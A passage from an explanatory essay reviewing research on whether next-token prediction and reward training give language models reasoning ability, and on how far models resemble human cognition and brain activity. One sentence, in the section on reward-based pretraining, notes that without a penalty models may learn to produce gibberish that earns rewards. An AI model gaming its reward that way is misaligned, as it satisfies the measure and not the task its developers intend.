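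Yue and colleagues also measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions. For the two problems they examined, it was about as high as for the base model's own more probable solutions. They conclude that current reward training makes a model find solutions more efficiently but adds no fundamentally new reasoning. Some experiments that Talwar and colleagues cite support this conclusion. In one, mathematical scores rose even when the rewards had little or no connection to correctness. In another, training on a single problem gave most of the usual gain. Such rewards contain too little information to teach much mathematics, so the models must have had most of the skill already.

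Yue and colleagues tested a small Qwen model that had trained, without rewards, on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. Unlike the reward-trained models in the study, it solved clearly more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Training on another model's solutions is next-token prediction, so here prediction widened the range of solvable problems. This is the study's best support for prediction training, but the solutions came from a model that had itself gone through reward training, and they contained far more explicit reasoning than most human text.

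### Lucky guesses, longer training and new combinations

With enough attempts, a model can be right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and Yue and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 attempts. A program that picked numbers at random would hit the right answer to a given problem with probability

1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 0.64

That is about 19 of 30 problems, as many as the reward-trained model solved. Models don't guess every answer equally often, so the real effect of luck could be larger or smaller.

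Yue and colleagues checked whether the base model was reaching correct answers by luck. They removed the AIME problems that it sometimes answered correctly without any working, and found a similar pattern on the remaining 18. They also read the solutions to problems that a model got right in under 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such school word problems, and for five of six such problems in the filtered AIME set, excluding one unclear case. These checks make pure luck an unlikely explanation for the whole result, but they cover few of the hard problems.

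Judging solutions by eye is also unreliable. The paper prints one solution as an example of the base model's correct reasoning. The problem is to find how many of 900 residents own all four of the things listed, given that they own various combinations of them. The model first gets a negative number, rejects it as impossible and starts again, so it showed some self-correction before any reward training. Its final attempt reaches the right answer, 73, but it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905, and the two errors cancel out.

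Programming offers cleaner evidence, since a wrong program rarely passes all its tests. Yue and colleagues list results for about 50 coding problems. The starting model solved 23, and the reward-trained model solved 20, including only one that the starting model had not. However, the starting model had already gone through instruction tuning, so this comparison is weak evidence about prediction on ordinary text.

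Longer training might give a different result. The experiment in the table used about 460,000 attempts, less than a tenth as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It also went through the same 2,000 problems almost 29 times, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through its questions 1.6 times. The base model did equally well on the training problems and new ones, but after 450 steps the trained model solved 42.5% of the training problems and only 28.3% of the new ones. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from repetition. When Yue and colleagues allowed 32 attempts per problem during training instead of eight, the model's range improved slightly. The base model still overtook it, and they leave open whether much more training would change that.

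The conclusion also depends on whether a new combination of old skills counts as a new skill. Suppose a problem needs five steps, and a base model gets each step right 20% of the time. The model can do every step, but for practical purposes it can't solve the whole problem, because it succeeds in only 0.2⁵ = 0.03% of attempts and has about an 8% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. If training on shorter problems raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it solves the long problem in 59% of single attempts.

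For this to work, the training problems have to start easy, because the model learns nothing from a problem it always fails. Xu and colleagues saw this with star graphs, where training on short paths first let networks learn longer ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that a curriculum can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. That would be consistent with Yue and colleagues' findings, because they trained on a fixed set of problems and limit their conclusion to current methods.

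### Getting more from a base model without training

If the base model can already reason, a better way of choosing its answers should reveal that ability. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* by raising the base model's probability for each complete answer to a power α, usually 4, and rescaling. This favours answers that were already likely.

Raising the probability of each whole answer to a power α differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token's probabilities separately. Suppose a solution can begin with *factor*, which leads to one answer with probability 0.4, or *expand*, which leads to three answers with probability 0.2 each. With α = 2, the whole-answer method weights each first step by the answers it leads to. *Factor* gets 0.4² = 0.16 and *expand* gets 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so *factor* is more likely. Lowering the temperature by the same amount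 squares the total probability of each first step. *Factor* still gets 0.16, but *expand* gets 0.6² = 0.36, so *expand* is more likely.

No program can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate. Their program picks a random point in the answer, has the model rewrite everything after it, and usually keeps the new version if the model assigns it a higher probability. This takes about nine times as many tokens as writing the answer once. The table shows results for Qwen 2.5-Math-7B, with and without reward training on mathematics.

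| Method | Competition mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science questions (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reward training | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling nearly matched reward training in mathematics and did better in programming, which the reward training had not covered. But lowering the temperature alone gave 19.4 of the 25.2 points that power sampling gained in mathematics, so any estimate of what rewards add depends heavily on how researchers run the base model. For Qwen 2.5-7B, Yue and colleagues report a base score of 34.5% on the same mathematics problems, while Karan and Du report 49.8%, or 62.8% at a low temperature. Both papers report about 75% after reward training.

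It is less clear why power sampling works. *Power-SMC* (2026) introduces a faster approximation that did at least as well as the original in 13 of 16 comparisons. Talwar and colleagues found that neither method produces the intended distribution. In one run of the faster method, 64 parallel answers shrank to the equivalent of about eight within 64 tokens, because a few likely ones crowded out the rest. Keeping the most likely of several partial answers gave most of the same gains. When they trained a model to match the intended distribution much more closely, the results were inconsistent. They also found that a modest amount of this training let a model solve more problems when given many attempts, although its only reward was the base model's own probabilities, so sharpening a model's output distribution doesn't always narrow the range of problems it can solve.

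Power sampling's gains also disappear on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME problems in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. Power sampling solved 9.6% of the 2024 problems and 13.8% of the 2025 ones, compared with 16.7% and 13.3% for always choosing the most likely token, and about 23% in both years for the reward-trained version. The probabilities a base model assigns seem to be a good guide to correct answers only where it already performs fairly well.

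In the same study, the researchers ran the base model and its reward-trained version side by side on 120 AIME problems to trace what reward training had changed. Whenever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, the researchers used the trained model's choice. Otherwise, the base model generated the token.

| Method | Solved in one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, with "Alright" as its first word | 13.2% |
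| The same, with the base model's likeliest token at each disagreement | 14.7% |
| The trained model's token at each disagreement | 18.4% |
| Reward-trained model | 19.3% |

Having the trained model supply only about 4% of the tokens recovered 90% of the gain. A single opening word recovered about a third. The trained model begins almost every answer with "Alright", which seems to lead the base model to write text in which someone works through a problem carefully. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit of the trained model's later choices.

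This is good evidence that the base model can carry out most of the reasoning once something else makes the key choices. But 4% of an average answer is about 250 tokens, and these may include most of the difficult decisions. A chess player would play much better with a grandmaster's advice on one move in twenty-five, but that wouldn't mean he already knew how to play that well.

### Reasoning data in pretraining

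In the dispute about pass@k, the base model is fixed, but developers choose its training text and can include worked reasoning, as the *Olmo 3* team did. In *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how much of the training text should be worked reasoning.

The first experiment used an artificial world of 64 things and eight relations, in which each fact links one thing to another through a relation. The training data for a small transformer included every fact on its own, but only some of the facts in chains of reasoning. The test chains used the other facts. Training on a mixture of single facts and chains worked better than training on either alone, and longer chains needed a larger share of single facts.

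For a simplified network, they derived the best share. If the chains have L steps and a fraction q of the facts never appears in one, then with z = L(1 − q), the best weight for single facts is approximately

1 / (2 − z + √(z² − z + 1))

With 30% of the facts missing from the chains, the formula gives 54% for two-step chains and 60% for four-step chains. The result is always between a third and two thirds, so the network never does best with chains alone. The formula supports part of the original argument, because it describes a network that learns to reason with facts it has seen stated but never used in a chain.

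The researchers also trained a language model with 150 million weights on 10 billion tokens, varying the proportions of mathematical web pages and worked solutions. They measured its loss on the solutions to school word problems. With web pages only, the loss was 1.785 nats per token. It fell to 1.608 when solutions made up 20% of the text. With solutions only, it rose to 7.513 because the model read the same 277 million tokens about 36 times. In a separate experiment, saving the solutions for later in training never helped. The researchers did not measure the share of problems solved or test whether the mixture affects later reward training.

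Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wang and others in which mathematical text and long chains of thought in midtraining improved both the base model and its results after reinforcement learning. They also cite Akter and others (2026), who found that reasoning examples lose some of their benefit when they are moved from pretraining to a later stage of training on examples. These findings make it harder to divide the credit between the stages, because when reward training works well, one reason may be that developers had already put the right kind of reasoning into the text the model learned to predict.

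### Rewarding thoughts that improve prediction

A method called RLP removes the boundary between the two kinds of training altogether. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, let a model write a short thought before it predicts the next token of an ordinary text. The reward is the improvement in the prediction:

reward = ln p(next token | text, thought) − ln p(next token | text)

In the text "The square root of 1,369 is 37", the model might give *37* a probability of 0.1 without a thought and 0.8 after one. The reward for that thought is ln(0.8/0.1) = ln 8 ≈ 2.1. A misleading thought that lowers the probability to 0.02 gets a reward of −1.6. The probability without a thought comes from a slowly updated average of the model's recent versions. The algorithm compares several thoughts for the same position and makes the better ones more likely, much as GRPO does with attempts at a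 problem. It needs no answer key because the text provides the next token.

The researchers applied RLP to Qwen3-1.7B-Base and compared it with ordinary further pretraining on the same text. The scores are averages over math and science tests.

| Version | Before post-training | After the same post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Original base model | 30.3% | 39.3% |
| More next-token prediction | 30.9% | 39.9% |
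| RLP | 36.0% | 42.5% |

Writing thoughts takes extra computation, but the researchers report that RLP still outperformed ordinary pretraining when the latter used 35 times as much text to compensate. With RLP, the average score of a model with 12 billion weights rose from 42.8% to 61.3%.

The gains varied across subjects and tests. In mathematics, the small model scored 31.7% with RLP and 30.8% with ordinary pretraining, so nearly all of the advantage came from science and general knowledge. The larger model's score on one set of competition problems fell from 70.6% to 57.2%, though post-training later reversed the loss. Both models had completed all or nearly all of their usual pretraining before RLP, so the results don't show what RLP would do if used from the beginning.

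RLP still rewards the model for predicting the text better, but it lets the model write intermediate steps first. Those steps can supply reasoning that the page leaves out. Ruan and colleagues got a similar benefit by adding thoughts to mathematical web pages. The RLP results suggest that part of what pretraining fails to teach is due to having to predict each token in a single forward pass, rather than to the goal of predicting text.

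### The case for rewards from the start

Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, want to replace next-token prediction as the first stage of training. They argue that it teaches a model to exploit correlations between tokens, and that later reward training can't easily undo this because it searches only near the solutions the model already tends to produce. If they are right, pretraining on next-token prediction would hinder later reward training as well as help it.

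Han and colleagues use the game of Go as their example. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to imitate human players and then improved through reinforcement learning. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned only from games against itself and became stronger. The two programs differed in other ways, so Han and colleagues ran a controlled comparison on a small 9×9 board. A network that learned from rewards alone won every game against one that had only imitated top players. Against networks that had imitated players and then trained on rewards, it won 66% of games when the penalty for moving away from the imitation during reward training was weak and 92% when it was strong.

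The difference between 66% and 92% suggests that much of the handicap came from the penalty. Han and colleagues accept that without a penalty, and with unlimited training, both kinds of network could play equally well. But they argue that language models need such a penalty, because otherwise the models may learn to write gibberish that earns rewards.

They also asked language models to write simple programs in two deliberately strange programming languages, after giving them the full rules and some examples. The models averaged 12% in one language and 29% in the other. OpenAI's o1, which had extensive reward training, did best overall, but in the harder language it sorted five items correctly only 1% of the time. This is evidence that skill in Python doesn't transfer easily, though the models date from 2024 and people would also find these languages difficult.

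Go is well suited to learning without human examples because the rules decide who has won and, on a 9×9 board, a player has at most 81 points to choose from at each turn. A language model chooses each token from tens of thousands. An untrained network choosing among 40,000 tokens has about a one in 1.6 billion chance of producing a particular two-token answer, so it would almost never earn a reward. Han and colleagues therefore propose starting with artificial tasks that use few tokens and moving to ordinary language once the network has learned to reason. They have not shown that reasoning learned this way carries over to language. DeepSeek-R1-Zero used no human solutions in its reinforcement learning, but it started from a pretrained model that already answered AIME problems correctly on 15.6% of attempts.

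### What FrontierMath can show

FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a set of very hard mathematical problems with answers that a program can check. Its top level, Tier 4, contains research-level problems, and the strongest systems of 2026 do very well on it. Their success refutes the claim that nothing built on next-token prediction could reach that level. It doesn't show that prediction was enough, because these systems were also trained with reinforcement learning, which is best suited to problems with checkable answers.

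A high score is still indirect evidence about pretraining. Rewards can improve a model only if it sometimes succeeds, so the base model must have been able to solve at least some of the easier training problems or have learned to from other examples. The score doesn't show how often the base model would have solved a Tier 4 problem. Measuring that would require giving the base model and the finished system the same problems, allowing both many attempts, and reading the successful solutions to rule out luck. Even this test would measure the effect of all the pretraining text, including any reasoning written by earlier models trained with rewards.

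## How far models resemble people

Scores in mathematics and programming are weak evidence that a model reasons like a person, because a model can match people's results using a different method. To test for similarity, researchers compare the mistakes that models and people make, and check whether a model's internal activity can predict activity in a human brain.

### Brains that learn by prediction

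Scott Alexander's argument that models resemble people starts with how brains learn. According to the neuroscience theory of predictive coding, the brain uses a mental model of its surroundings to predict what it will sense next. It then compares the prediction with the actual sensory signals and adjusts itself to reduce the error.

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Alexander describes people and AI systems as products of several layers of optimisation. The human genome is too small to store a native language or a mother's face, so evolution gave people ways of learning such things. He considers predictive coding the most powerful of these. In his analogy, AI companies correspond to evolution and next-token prediction to predictive coding. Both learners end up with a model of the world. For example, someone facing a tiger must know that tigers pounce to predict what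 they will see next.

Alexander also finds models and people about equally strange at the lowest level of description. Claude tracks line length with positions along a curve, and one research team has described doughnut-shaped patterns in the activity of brain cells that track location.

This is a good reply to the claim that humans think while models merely predict, since learning by prediction evidently doesn't stop a brain from thinking. But it doesn't show that brains and models think alike. Alexander expects some differences between their algorithms, which may be important, because the two systems learned to predict different things and have different histories.

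Networks of the same design can learn different procedures from the same objective, as the diffusion models did on star graphs, and a brain and a transformer have very different designs. Roundtable's *AI Capability isn't Humanness* points out that people think with slow signals and a small working memory, and often have to act immediately, while a model processes its whole prompt in parallel and has learned from far more text than anyone could read. Roundtable expects further scaling to widen the gap. It has an interest in this conclusion because it sells a service that checks whether a user is human. The differences it lists are real, but only experiments can show how much they affect reasoning.

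### Believable conclusions

People reason better when logic agrees with what they already believe, a pattern psychologists call a content effect. For example, many people accept the argument that all students read, some people who read also write essays, and therefore some students write essays. The argument is invalid, because the readers who write essays might all be non-students. People are much less likely to accept an argument of the same form when it concludes that some students are professors. In a 1983 experiment, participants accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

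Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave newly written problems to people and five language models. The easiest task was to complete sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...", and both people and models did well whatever the content. The second task was to judge arguments like the one about students, and people and all five models were more accurate when logic and belief agreed.

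The third task was a puzzle with four cards. One version gives the rule that anyone who drinks alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16". To check the rule, you have to turn over "beer" and "16". Most people fail when the rule is about arbitrary letters and numbers. In an earlier study, academic mathematicians got fewer than half of such puzzles right. The models also did better with realistic rules, though the advantage was only marginally significant for two of the five models.

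Arguments that people often got wrong tended to be difficult for the models too, even among arguments of the same type. In the first two tasks, the models also favored one answer over the other more strongly on problems that people answered quickly. But the mistakes on the card puzzle differed. People tended to pick the two cards that the rule mentions. The models made this mistake less often and were right more often, but they were more likely than people to pick a card to which the rule doesn't apply, such as "soda".

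Base models and instruction-tuned models did not differ consistently, so pretraining seems to be enough to produce the effect. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models may copy people's bad inferences from the training text, or that people and models may independently learn to favour believable conclusions, because most of what they encounter is believable and the habit usually helps. Only the second explanation would be evidence that similar pressures lead people and models to reason in similar ways, and the experiment's results are consistent with both.

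*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) tested newer open models on 1,280 arguments. The table shows how often two Qwen models judged an argument's validity correctly, with and without a written chain of thought.

| Argument | Qwen 2.5-32B, immediate answer | Qwen 2.5-32B, written steps | Qwen3-14B, immediate answer | Qwen3-14B, written steps |
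|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 100.0% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 95.3% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 60.9% | 93.1% | 60.9% | 92.5% |
| Invalid, believable | 67.5% | 86.6% | 90.8% | 99.1% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 98.0% | 100.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |

The researchers measure the content effect by comparing believable and unbelievable conclusions, separately for valid and invalid arguments, and averaging the two differences. When Qwen 2.5-32B answered immediately, the difference was 39.1 points for valid arguments and 30.5 for invalid ones, an average of 34.8. Writing out steps before answering reduced the average to about 10 points for that model, and from 21.3 to less than 2 for Qwen3-14B.

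The researchers also looked for the cause inside the models. They averaged a model's internal activity just before it labelled arguments valid, then subtracted the average for arguments it labelled invalid. This gave a direction in the model's internal space that represents validity. They found a direction for truth in the same way, using single statements the model labelled true or false. The similarity between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. It was between 0.53 and 0.64 for validity and truth, but never above 0.13 for validity and two unrelated concepts. Adding the truth direction to the model's activity could change its answer from "invalid" to "valid". These results suggest that the models' internal representations don't fully separate validity from truth.

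It isn't clear that people and models make the mistake for the same reason. The most influential theory of human content effects attributes them to a fast, intuitive system that competes with a slower, analytical one, and some brain-imaging studies support this theory. Lampinen and colleagues note that a single transformer can produce both biased and careful answers, depending on the task and prompt, without a second system built into it.

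The strongest models of 2025 hardly show the effect. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) compared 14 models' accuracy on 82 arguments where logic and belief agree with their accuracy on 78 where they conflict. The difference was 1.4 points for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.8 for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, but 31.6 for Llama 3.3 70B and 28.0 for a "thinking" version of Qwen3-Next.

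The large differences are less reliable than they look. Poddar and colleagues counted nonsense conclusions, such as "some zimons are not glorps", as unbelievable. Their totals imply that 64 of the 82 arguments in the first group are invalid, but only 20 of the 78 in the second. A model that labelled every argument invalid, regardless of content, would therefore score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, a difference of 52 points. The thinking model correctly identified only 43% of the valid arguments but nearly all the invalid ones. Those two rates would produce a difference of about 30 points without any content effect, so the model's 28-point difference is no evidence of one. The small differences for the top models are more informative, because those models were right on more than 98% of the arguments in both groups.

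Writing out the reasoning doesn't always remove this bias. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that chains of thought often have the same bias as immediate answers. For example, a model may write steps that look logical, then reject a conclusion because birds obviously aren't cows. The models had up to 512 tokens for each answer, far fewer than reasoning models normally use.

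Many models resemble people in making this error when they answer immediately, but the resemblance largely disappears in the best reasoning models of 2025. A person trained in logic, given time and paper, would probably also make the error less often, so its disappearance doesn't prove that models have become less human. However, the error is poor evidence that today's strongest systems resemble people.

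### Common answers and common tasks

In other experiments, researchers used the training objective to predict mistakes that people would be unlikely to make. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that models trained on next-token prediction would do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even if likelihood is irrelevant to the task. They also expected models to do better at tasks that appear often in text than at equally hard tasks that appear rarely.

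One of their tasks was decoding shift ciphers, the kind talkie decoded. People on internet forums often use a shift of 13 letters to hide spoilers, and it is about 60 times more common online than a shift of 2. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence with a shift of 13 as "Well, if they don't come, so be it." It decoded the same sentence with a shift of 2 as "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it." A person who knows how to move each letter back could decode both.

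When GPT-4 decoded messages whose letters had been shifted 13 places, a common cipher, it got 51% right if the answer was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% if the answer was an unlikely string of words such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Its accuracy at reversing the order of a list of words also fell from 97% to 53% when the answer was unlikely. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

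McCoy and colleagues explain the effect of likely answers with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) × P(answer)

A cipher has only one correct decoding, so the first factor on the right should be zero for every wrong sentence, and the second factor shouldn't matter. But a network's estimates are never perfect. Suppose its estimate of the first factor is ten times higher for the correct sentence than for a wrong one, but the wrong sentence is 100 times more likely as ordinary English. The network will then give the wrong sentence ten times the probability of the correct one.

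This resembles a content effect, because in both cases the model defaults to the expected answer when it is uncertain of the correct one. People also misread unusual sentences as familiar ones, so the difference between people and GPT-4 may be one of degree. It is harder to find a human parallel for the effect of task frequency, at least in someone who works through the cipher letter by letter. McCoy and colleagues mostly asked GPT-4 to answer without writing steps. They claim that some tasks are harder for models than others, not that models can't do them.

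McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested a preview of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in a follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). It did much better, especially on rare tasks, but its accuracy still depended on how likely the answer was. On the cipher, accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It also tended to write more hidden reasoning when the answer was unlikely.

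o1 was nearly perfect on most rare tasks, so accuracy alone could not show whether they were harder for it than the common ones. For example, it almost always formed correct acronyms from the first letters of words (the common task) and from their second letters (the rare one), but it used far more tokens on the rare task. When the researchers made sorting harder by choosing only words that begin with *i*, o1 did clearly better at putting them in alphabetical order than in reverse.

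McCoy and colleagues conclude that a model's behaviour reflects everything developers trained it to do, so reasoning training can weaken the effects of prediction training without erasing them. The o1 results are two years old, and there seems to be no comparable test of a leading model from 2025 or 2026. Such a test would need to use much longer ciphers or count reasoning tokens, because accuracy shows no pattern when a model makes no mistakes.

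### A model of people's choices

Psychologists trained Llama 3.1 70B further on written records of 160 psychological experiments so that it would behave like people (*Centaur*, 2024). The resulting model predicted the choices of participants who were not in its training data better than the original Llama did. In almost every experiment, it also did better than models that psychologists had designed for that task.

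In a two-stage task, a player makes a first choice, which usually leads to one second stage and sometimes to another, and then a second choice that may bring a reward. Some players repeat a first choice that was followed by a reward. Others use a better strategy, which takes into account whether the first choice led to the usual second stage or the rare one. Da Pelo and colleagues report that Centaur's average loss on people's choices in this task was 0.51 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.60 for the option the person chose. Guessing evenly between two options would give 0.69 nats. When Centaur played by itself, its choices showed a mix of the two strategies similar to people's. However, Da Pelo and colleagues point out that it has no explicit mechanism for evaluating first choices as the better strategy requires.

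Critics found tasks on which Centaur behaved quite unlike a person. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* describes tests in which its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. O'Grady (2025), in a *Science* news article, reports criticism that Centaur could recall far more digits than people can and gave superhuman reaction times. A model with such a memory would be of little use to a psychologist studying why people forget long numbers.

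In *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) questioned whether Centaur understands the experiments or relies on superficial statistical cues. They systematically altered its input text, and in their subtitle they refer to a "fundamental limitation" in understanding instructions. Past choices can be a strong cue. For example, if a participant has picked the left option nine times in a row, a model can predict the tenth choice without knowing what the options mean.

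Predicting the next choice is an easier test than producing a whole series of choices that looks human. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur on each ability separately, comparing it with Llama and specialised psychological models. Their title compares Centaur unfavourably with AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects to the project itself, arguing that Centaur models behaviour without modelling cognition, and that the same method could fit any kind of data, including data no human produced.

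Centaur may still be useful to psychologists. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), it stood in for 25 participants in each of a series of experiments, choosing between pairs of options. AI agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro developed theories to explain the choices, and the researchers checked these theories against ten experiments with real people. According to the paper's subtitle, such theories can generalise to humans, so Centaur's choices must share some regularities with people's, at least in tasks of this type.

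Centaur's success also shows that a pretrained model is a good starting point for predicting human choices. But its developers trained it to match those choices, so its success is weak evidence that pretraining alone makes a model decide as people do.

### How to score a model against a brain

Brain recordings offer a comparison that doesn't depend on answers. Researchers record people's brain activity while they read or listen to sentences, then run a language model on the same sentences. For each measured location in the brain, they look for the weighted sum of the model's internal values that best matches the recorded response:

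predicted response = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ to xₙ are the model's internal values for a sentence, and w₁ to wₙ are the weights. The researchers fit the weights on some of the sentences, use them to predict responses to the rest, and calculate how well the predictions correlate with the recordings. Because recordings are noisy, researchers often divide this correlation by a ceiling based on how consistent responses are across people. If the correlation is 0.3 and the ceiling is 0.5, the brain-alignment score is 0.6.

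AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, followed such scores through training. They used models in eight sizes and 34 checkpoints (saved versions) covering about 300 billion tokens of pretraining. The brain data came from the language network, a set of regions mostly on the left side of the brain that respond strongly to language.

For roughly the first 128 million tokens of training, the scores stayed close to those of an untrained network. They then rose sharply, peaked at around 8 billion tokens and stayed about level after that. Models of very different sizes followed nearly the same pattern.

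The researchers also tested formal and functional competence at each checkpoint. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) explains that formal competence covers the rules of language, such as grammar and the forms and meanings of words, while functional competence includes reasoning, knowledge of the world and understanding other people. Alignment followed formal competence much more closely than functional competence, which kept improving long after alignment had levelled off.

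*Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) reports that as a model trains, its representations start to predict activity on the left side of the brain better than on the right. In one model, this happened between 5 and 13 billion tokens, just when the model began to write well-formed sentences. Its scores on school mathematics and common-sense reasoning did not change in step with the asymmetry.

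A high brain score is therefore mainly evidence about grammar, and even for grammar it doesn't show that the model and the brain carry out the same steps. The fitted weights can pick out any information in the model that varies with the brain signal, possibly something as simple as sentence length. A model with more internal values also gives the fit more variables to use. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that a model's size did not reliably predict its score once they controlled for the number of values. The score also depends on how researchers divide the data, because brain activity changes slowly. If they fit the weights on one moment of a story and test them on the next, a method can score well just by predicting that little has changed.

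*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) offers some evidence that scores for predicting brain activity reflect something the models use. The researchers altered BERT, GPT-2 and Llama models so that their internal activity no longer predicted brain recordings well, and compared them with versions that kept this ability. The altered models did worse on most tests of grammar and other linguistic knowledge. One explanation is that models and brains both need the information that the alteration removed. That would be a real similarity, even if they process the information differently. The study did not test mathematics or programming.

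### Better prediction and a poorer fit

Readers slow down at unexpected words. Researchers can therefore compare a model with people by calculating how surprising each word is to the model, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that word, and checking how well this predicts reading times. If people and models relied on the same expectations, better models should predict human reading times more accurately.

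Early in training, language models come to resemble people more as they get better at predicting text. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that brain alignment, fit to reading times and prediction of text all improved together up to about 2 billion tokens. After that, the connection between prediction and the other two measures faded. In the larger models, brain alignment and fit to reading times even moved in opposite directions late in training. The researchers suggest that models pass human skill at prediction around then and begin to learn patterns that people don't use. Brain alignment stayed high, so the models still resembled people by that measure, but better prediction was no longer a reliable sign of greater resemblance.

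Oh and Schuler (2023) found a similar split between models of different sizes in *Why Does Surprisal from Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit to Human Reading Times?* They compared five models from one family and eight from another. Within each family, the larger models were better at predicting text but worse at predicting how long people take to read it. Names accounted for part of this mismatch. A large model that has memorised many names may be almost certain of a minor politician's surname after reading the first name, while a human reader still slows down. Oh and Schuler attribute the poorer fit to this memorisation.

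These studies used older, openly available models, all far smaller than today's leading systems. They still count against the simple claim that lower loss always makes a model more human. The models that best match people fall somewhere between an untrained network and a very good predictor.

### Neuroscience read backwards

In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) tested whether a model needs text in the order people read it to match human experts. They trained GPT-2 models of three sizes from scratch on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers published between 2002 and 2022. They trained a second set on the same papers with the characters reversed, so that "critical" became "lacitirc".

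The test, BrainBench, contains 200 summaries of recent neuroscience studies, each paired with a version in which an expert changed the result, for example from a decrease to an increase. Each model's answer was the version whose words it predicted better. A group of 171 neuroscientists had already taken the test.

The smallest models did about as well as the neuroscientists, and the largest did better. The backward models were worse at predicting their text than the forward ones, perhaps because people developed language for speaking and hearing in one direction. They still scored slightly higher on the test, although the difference was not significant.

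Both the forward and backward models also differed from the experts in which items were hard for them. Across items, the correlation with the experts' accuracy was only 0.13 for the forward models and 0.05 for the backward ones, while the models correlated with each other at 0.69 on average. Noise in the experts' averages may account for some of this gap.

Nobody could learn neuroscience from papers spelled backwards, so the backward models' success is strong evidence that expert-level results on this test don't require a human way of learning or reading. If anything, their success supports the capability claim, because the reversed papers still contained their findings and prediction was enough to extract them. However, choosing between two summaries may need much less reasoning than designing a study or explaining its result.

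### Code outside the language areas

Brain scores concern the language network, but people seem to do much of their reasoning outside it. In *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*, Ivanova and colleagues (2020) scanned people while they worked out what short programs would do. The programs were written in Python or ScratchJr, a picture-based language for children. For comparison, the participants also solved problems with the same content written in ordinary sentences.

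The sentences strongly activated the language network, but the code activated it weakly or not at all, even though Python looks a lot like English. The code instead strongly activated regions on both sides of the brain that people also use for mathematics, logic and other demanding tasks.

A model trained on text may learn to do more than the brain's language network does, because people write with their whole brains. A program or a proof contains the results of reasoning that took place outside the language areas, and training a model to predict such text can reward it for reproducing that reasoning by whatever means it has. A transformer also has no part designed only for language, so the same layers can handle both grammar and tracing a variable.

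The imaging weakens one argument that models resemble people. Programmers mostly use brain regions outside the language network to understand code, so even a perfect match between a model and that network would reveal little about whether the model understands code as they do. To test this, researchers would have to compare models with activity in those other regions while people read code.

Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, sees language models as proof that a system can gain significant reasoning ability across many subjects from text alone. He attributes this to language describing situations in a compressed form, which leaves far fewer details to get in the way of an inference. All of *War and Peace* takes up about as much storage as half a minute of low-quality video. Rothschild leaves open how much human reasoning depends on language. People could have developed reasoning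 first and then shaped language to express it, whereas models had to get their reasoning from language.

### Games without instructions

Models and people differ in what they find easy, which suggests that they reason differently. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of small interactive environments that resemble video games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. People can solve all of the environments. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5%, though such models could already write a compiler.

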